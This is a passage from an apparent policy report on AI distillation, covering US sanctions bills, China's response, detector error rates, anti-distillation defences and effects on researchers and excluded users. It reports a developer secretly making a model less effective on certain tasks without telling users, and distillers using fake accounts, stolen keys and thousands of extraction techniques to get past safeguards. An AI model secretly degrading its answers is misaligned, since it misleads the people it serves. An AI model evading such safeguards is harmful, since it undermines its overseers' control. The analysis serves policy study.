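Neither bill sets a standard of proof for the public list or gives companies a right to reply before publication. The Center for Data Innovation, which supports the House bill, wants stronger evidence requirements because the government would probably rely on disclosures from AI companies, which compete with the companies they accuse.

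Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. By then, congressional leaders had agreed to add three other measures, all on chips or chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed. Scott also co-sponsors the BLADE Act (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill*, 2026), which is before his committee. Both distillation bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, separately or as part of another bill. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The proposals still have a good chance of returning because they have support from both parties.

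### China's position

Chinese officials deny the accusations and defend distillation as standard practice, but in the July 2026 talks they said they were open to acting against outright theft, which leaves some room for an agreement. It could cover stolen credentials and false identities, which Beijing could accept without conceding that distillation is wrong.

Beijing could cite another example in its complaint of a double standard. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

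Critics also point out that American companies trained their models on other people's work without asking. Khawam replies that authors can sue those companies in American courts. Anthropic, for instance, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. An American developer has no remedy as practical against a company in China. Khawam's reply is a better response to the legal objection than to the moral one.

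Beijing objected to trade restrictions well before its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in September. In June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of "abusing" the Entity List to contain Chinese companies, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The article also described the delay in listing DeepSeek as a welcome sign of steadier relations.

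### Would sanctions deter distillers?

A threat deters a company only if stopping makes the punishment less likely. Suppose distillation is worth B to a developer and sanctions would cost it S. The probability of sanctions is p if it continues and q if it stops. Stopping pays when

(p − q) × S > B.

In an invented example, a developer gains $50 million from distillation (B) and would lose $500 million if sanctioned (S). If stopping cut the risk of sanctions from 50% to 10%, the developer would avoid an expected loss of $200 million, so it would be better off stopping. If stopping cut the risk only to 45%, it would avoid an expected loss of just $25 million and would be better off continuing. Zhipu is already on the Entity List for other reasons, and the committee has already approved listing DeepSeek, so another threat of listing gives either company little reason to change.

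The best argument for the House bill's discretion comes from Just Security, which argues that a President who may impose sanctions can postpone them, attach conditions or trade them for better conduct, while automatic penalties rule this out. Under the BLADE Act, a developer that had already distilled Claude would face the same penalties whether or not it stopped, unless the President granted a waiver. Automatic penalties would, however, give developers that had not yet started more reason not to. Discretion only helps if distillers think the President might impose sanctions, and the long pause in Entity listings gives them reason to doubt it. IAPS therefore wants the White House to state publicly which powers it intends to use.

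A 2015 agreement between the US and China over hacking offers some encouragement. That September, after reports that President Obama was preparing sanctions, President Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye found in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall began in 2014, and FireEye thought that China's military reforms and public exposure of the hacking had also contributed. By 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the agreement. The threat of sanctions may have helped for a time, but the Chinese state controlled many of the hackers, and it has less direct control over private developers.

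Retaliation could harm the United States far more than distillation does. American AI developers sell little in China, so Khawam expects Beijing to retaliate by restricting critical minerals. Beijing restricted them in October 2025, ten days after BIS's rule on subsidiaries took effect, though other American measures had also given it reason to retaliate. The two governments then suspended both the rule and the mineral restrictions. Beijing could use the same threat again, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which are used in some powerful magnets.

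Sanctions may also push distillers towards other sources, since a developer cut off from American hosts can still buy transcripts or use second-hand distillation. Just Security cites a study by a Taiwanese research institute which found that distilled skills spread among Chinese developers in ways that penalties on individual companies cannot easily prevent. Toner considers several other causes of Chinese progress at least as important as distillation, so even sanctions that ended distillation would not stop China from catching up.

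Courts can also block sanctions that rest on weak evidence. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, which Anthropic has since accused of distillation, on a list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon's reasons included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investment in 5G and AI. A federal judge blocked the designation within two months, and the Pentagon dropped it. A sanctioned developer could similarly cite the September advisory's mistakes about dates and models in a lawsuit.

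The case for penalties is therefore strongest against intermediaries caught using stolen keys or false identities. The evidence against them does not depend on how much any model gained, Beijing has less reason to defend them, and one reseller may serve several distillers. For developers, a ban on using American services would target the conduct at issue while leaving their existing assets and foreign customers alone. Blocking a company as large as Alibaba would need much better evidence than the government has published, and a plan in case China restricts rare earths again.

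## Wrongful blocking and effects on research and competition

A customer whose account a developer closes by mistake may have no recourse except the developer's own appeal form, whereas Xiaomi persuaded a judge to block a weak case against it. Mistaken closures are hard to avoid because honest customers vastly outnumber distillers and send many of the same requests.

### Why a small error rate matters

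In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 distillers and 999 innocent accounts, so slightly more than half of the flagged accounts are innocent. If distillers left and only 100 of their accounts remained, the same detector would flag 90 of those and about 1,000 innocent accounts, so about 92% of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

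Suppose the developer acts only when a second, equally accurate detector agrees. If the two detectors are independent, the developer will act against 810 distillers and about one innocent account. The developer misses 90 more distillers than with one detector, but spares nearly 1,000 innocent customers.

Real detectors are not independent. One might look for repeated templates and the other for use without idle periods, and a company that uses a model to mark exam papers overnight would trigger both. If 1,000 innocent accounts trigger the first detector and 20% of them also trigger the second, 200 remain, instead of the one expected if the detectors were independent. Agreement between two companies may be even weaker evidence if one of them was acting on the other's tip.

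The developer can still match its response to the evidence. After one flag, an account in the first example has a 47% chance of belonging to a distiller. That may justify asking for identification or lowering a usage limit, but it is a poor reason to shut down someone's product.

A shared blocklist makes each wrongful flag more harmful. Suppose four developers serve the same million customers and each uses its own independent detector of this quality. Together, they would flag about 3,990 innocent customers, nearly all of whom could still use the other three developers. If all four automatically ban everyone on a common list, those 3,990 customers lose access to all four.

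Blocklists also go out of date. 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024) found that hundreds of websites trying to keep out Anthropic's web crawler had copied old instructions, so they blocked two crawlers that Anthropic no longer used but not the current one. Other sites blocked every crawler, which can also shut out search engines and academic researchers. An old list of a transfer station's addresses could likewise miss the station's new relays and block households whose connections the station no longer uses.

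### What Anthropic's 0.1% measures

Anthropic says its distillation safeguards have a false positive rate below 0.1%. The Tribune links the figure to the two-stage classifier. Because that classifier examines requests, the figure is most likely the share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked, not of customers. Anthropic used a similar measure for an earlier classifier aimed at weapons questions, which raised refusals by 0.38% of all traffic, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*.

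The more requests a customer sends, the more likely they are to be wrongly blocked at least once. If each legitimate request had an independent 0.1% chance of a block, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one. In practice the errors probably cluster, so that most customers never see one but those whose ordinary work resembles extraction may see many. Repeated blocks matter because, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports, accounts with repeated extraction attempts face tighter limits and possible bans. Legitimate software that keeps making the same kind of request can trigger a series of blocks, just as a persistent distiller can.

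Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts. If 1% of those closures were mistakes, 300 of every 30,000 closed accounts would have belonged to innocent customers.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produces no answer. The charges cover distillation blocks in categories where Anthropic measures false positives below 0.1%, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that the list of categories may change as it refines those measurements. Honest customers blocked by mistake also pay, as Clubic points out, but the amount will usually be small. At the price of $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, a blocked request of 50,000 tokens would cost 25 cents.

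But the charge is also small for a distiller. The company that tried more than 12,000 extraction techniques would have paid about $600 at that price if every request had contained 10,000 tokens and Anthropic had charged for them all. Bans probably deter such a company much more. Anthropic could refund charges for confirmed mistakes at little cost.

### Visible refusals and hidden changes

An honest customer who receives a refusal at least knows that something has gone wrong. AWS's documentation for Claude Fable 5 shows that a refused request returns a category, such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. The refusal may also include a credit towards retrying on another model. The customer can reword the request, switch models or complain. A distiller can use the same information to adjust its next attempt, so some defenders prefer to hide how they respond.

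NSA, CISA and FBI advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the developer in the illustration did this after a single flag, it would give altered answers to more innocent customers than distillers. An innocent programmer might then put a slightly faulty function into a product and blame their own work when it failed.

In June 2026, Anthropic tried hidden limits on Claude Fable because it was worried about models speeding up their own development. According to the system card, Anthropic's technical report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the company made Fable less effective at work such as building pre-training pipelines and designing AI chips. It did this without telling the user, by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or altering a small part of its weights.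 In the same system card, however, Anthropic described its interventions against distillation as visible.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply a heavy burden on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. The true share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users. Many were presumably doing AI research, and Willison reports that Anthropic backed down after widespread outrage from researchers. This suggests that customers may not accept a product that gets worse without warning, even for safety reasons.

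### Text designed to harm a student model

Researchers have been trying to produce text that people can use but student models cannot learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the aim as two conditions. S is a student trained on the original text and S′ one trained on the altered text, T is the teacher and T′ the teacher with the defence switched on, and Acc is accuracy on a test:

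Acc(S) − Acc(S′) > δ

Acc(T) − Acc(T′) ≤ ε

The defender wants δ to be large and ε small. For example, with δ at 20 percentage points and ε at 1, a student that would have scored 60% must score below 40%, while a teacher that scored 90% must still reach 89%.

Antidistillation Sampling, a 2025 method, changes how the teacher model chooses tokens. A language model scores every possible next token and tends to pick those with high scores. The method uses a small stand-in for the student model to estimate how much each token would harm a model trained on it, then raises the scores of the harmful tokens. A setting called λ controls how much the scores are raised. A second method, DOGe, retrains the last layer of the teacher so that its output misleads student models.

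Antidistillation Sampling and DOGe both do obvious damage to a model's output. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that Antidistillation Sampling often produced ungrammatical text, nonsense tokens and endless loops, while DOGe's text changed topic abruptly or repeated the same points in different words. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that stronger protection often came with less natural language and notably less accurate answers.

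The two conditions above allow some of this damage because the second counts only the teacher's correct answers, so a teacher can pass while its explanations become useless. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this "anti-distillation hacking". In its example, from a set of school mathematics problems, the reasoning drifts between languages and breaks into malformed fragments, which would be little help to a pupil who wanted to know how to solve the problem.

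Newer methods try to do less harm. *Answer-then-Edit* rewrites the teacher model's reasoning only after the model has finished its work, so the final answer stays as accurate as before. But it protects the reasoning partly by presenting it in a more complicated way, which may also make it harder for people to follow. *Hiding in Plain Sight* aims for changes that are difficult to detect. Defenders need that because distillers check the quality of what they collect, but an innocent customer who would notice garbled text may miss a plausible but misleading explanation.

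The damage to the student may not last, either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose title states its main finding, includes experiments with Antidistillation Sampling at three strengths. The experiments used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion, far smaller than the models in dispute. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning removed most of the advantage of training on exact reasoning.

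Much of this research also assumes that users can read the model's full reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic already hide it, so they would have to alter the summaries or the answers, which customers pay for. Because the benefit is doubtful, developers should prefer visible refusals unless they have strong evidence against an account.

Watermarking is a gentler alternative. The developer slightly changes word choice to form a statistical pattern, then looks for that pattern in a suspected student model. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) notes that this mainly detects copying afterwards rather than preventing it. But it could supply evidence for attribution without spoiling anyone's answers.

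### Researchers, open models and start-ups

Safety researchers do many of the things that distillers do. To test a model, they may send it thousands of questions from one template, ask for step-by-step reasoning, try known jailbreaks, and have a second model grade the results overnight. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers most often exploited those routes. The reason is understandable, but the checks burden groups that have few staff to deal with them.

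Preserved thinking, which Anthropic's support page presents as a defence against distillers who edit conversations, can also interfere with experiments, because researchers edit earlier messages to find out what changes a model's behaviour. If they have to continue without Claude's earlier reasoning, they are testing a slightly different system from the one customers use. Hiding the reasoning also prevents outsiders from checking it for signs of deception or faulty logic.

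Open-weight projects face a legal problem more than a technical one. The large American developers forbid customers to train competing models on outputs, while DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows its use "for training other LLMs", as VentureBeat notes. A university that wants to publish a distilled model can therefore take much less legal risk by distilling a Chinese model than an American one. Stricter enforcement by American developers could push more researchers towards Chinese models. The White House has an interest in avoiding this. Kratsios, who issued its memorandum against covert distillation campaigns, also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to Sokhansanj.

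The clause's effect on start-ups depends largely on what "competing" means. Suppose a small company has Claude label 50,000 contracts and then trains a cheap model on them to find unusual clauses. The new model cannot write code or discuss history, but it replaces Claude for one paid task. Because Claude can do almost any work with text, almost any specialised language model competes with it to some extent, and the restriction covers more businesses as Claude improves. A company that can't predict how Anthropic will interpret the restriction may keep paying for Claude instead of training its own model, or may use a different provider's model to label its training data.

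Some restriction is fair because developers spend heavily on training and would have less reason to do so if any customer could use the results to build a cheap rival. That argument is much stronger against a company copying Claude's general abilities than against the contract start-up. A developer also gains commercially from reading its own no-competition term broadly, so breaching that term should not by itself put a customer on a list meant for security threats. Developers that jointly banned a customer for such a breach would also risk having the ban treated as a boycott under antitrust law.

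The leading companies already have more computing power and user data than anyone else. Sokhansanj worries that the market may become more concentrated if they can also learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them. Before Congress adopts stronger restrictions, Sokhansanj would have CAISI find out how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models already provide the same help. The campaigns reported since that proposal make it hard to justify delaying action against fake accounts, but they don't show whether new limits on honest customers would make anyone safer.

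### Users in excluded countries

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or Russia, and cites national security as its reason for excluding China. A student in Shanghai who uses a false address breaks Anthropic's rules even if they only want help with an essay, so closing their account is not a false positive under those rules, although the student loses the service because of what other people might do with it.

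Enforcement became stricter in the autumn. According to Astera's *Anthropic усилила контроль доступа к Claude через VPN*, users in Hong Kong began reporting on 2 October that they had suddenly lost accounts they had used for months through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Russian users also reported mass closures that month.

Telling an excluded user from a permitted one can be difficult. AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude* describes the suspension of a customer who had always connected from the same Finnish internet address and paid with their own Uzbek bank card. Anthropic supports both countries. It cited "unusual activity" and rejected an appeal in under three days, but did not explain what was unusual, so the customer could not correct a mistake if there was one. This is only the customer's version of events, and Anthropic may have had a good reason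 to doubt their location, since they say only that they "formally" connected from a supported country.

The newspaper Vedomosti used Anthropic's stock market filing to estimate that the company earned $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion from rule-breaking users between January and September 2026, or 5 to 7% of its revenue, as Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* reports. The estimate covers unauthorised resale as well as use from excluded countries, and does not separate distillers from ordinary users. Anthropic explained that finding such accounts takes time and that it keeps receiving payments until it finds them.

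Excluding whole countries may help distillers by sending honest users to the transfer stations where distillers hide. Letting verified individuals in those countries use Claude with low limits might reduce the number of those users, but it would conflict with Anthropic's security policy and give distillers another kind of account to fake.

### The training-data objection

In response to Anthropic's complaints in February, PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* observed that the company trained its own models on copyrighted work but objected when others trained on Claude. Computer Weekly listed several disputes over AI companies' use of other people's material. Music publishers were suing Anthropic for $3 billion over the alleged piracy of more than 20,000 songs, and OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. In Britain, 15,000 people had joined a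 planned claim against Google and Microsoft over the use of personal data. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own conduct differed from that of the Chinese companies, but received no reply before publication.

The developers have also collected material on a large scale. 404 Media reports that the repair website iFixit counted nearly a million visits from Anthropic's crawler in one day in 2024. That is about ten times the number of prompts in the campaign Google described, although answering a prompt costs far more than serving a web page. Distillers at least pay for many of the answers they collect, except when they use stolen cards or keys.

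Anthropic replies that training on books and songs is lawful "fair use". It told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a model learns statistical relationships between words and does not replace the original works in the market. A distiller, by contrast, uses Claude's answers to build a substitute for Claude. Many authors would dispute the claim that models don't replace their works, since a model that writes fiction on request may well take some of their readers. The argument also helps Anthropic less than it seems to, because fair use is a defence to copyright claims and copyright probably doesn't protect Claude's answers.

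In June 2025 a federal judge drew a more useful distinction in the authors' case against Anthropic, holding that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for about $3,000 per work for roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). If the same distinction were applied to distillation, using fake accounts and stolen keys would be wrong, but learning from someone else's work would not be wrong in itself. The developers' record therefore does not excuse the covert campaigns, but it weakens the developers' case for a new right to stop honest customers from learning from outputs.

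### Correcting mistakes

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 offers a partial model for blocklists. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report. If the person disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it cannot verify. Most negative entries expire after seven years.

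Entries about distillers should expire much sooner, perhaps after a few days for an internet address and a few months for a prompt template. To renew an entry, a company would need fresh evidence from its own logs. Otherwise two companies could keep renewing a mistaken entry by copying it from each other.

A blocked customer should learn the general reason for the block and whether it came from another company's warning. This would give a distiller little help, because a banned distiller already knows that the developer has found the account, and the developer could keep secret the exact signal that led to the block. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, and if it succeeds, every company that received the customer's entry should delete it. Distillers might flood the system with appeals from fake accounts, so developers could require appellants to prove their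 identity, which a real business can do more easily than a distiller with 5,000 invented ones. None of this can work when a developer secretly alters its answers instead of blocking the account, because the customer won't know there is anything to appeal.

An independent auditor could check how often companies close accounts wrongly. The auditor would need confidential access to a random sample of closed accounts, including the evidence against them. If a sample of 200 contained no mistakes, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all closures were wrong. In the illustration at the start, where the developer acted on a single flag, a sample of that size would include about 105 innocent accounts. Auditors should also compare error rates between groups, because a low average could hide frequent mistakes affecting universities or particular countries.

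Research exemptions need limits because distillers have often posed as academics and start-ups. A developer could give each verified project its own key and a quota of, say, 50,000 exchanges. That would be enough for many safety tests but only 0.03% of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July. The quota would not prevent small-scale distillation, but developers mostly tolerate that from academics.

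Developers should not have sole control over which researchers get access, because they could refuse their critics. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. It also suggests that developers could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who gets access.
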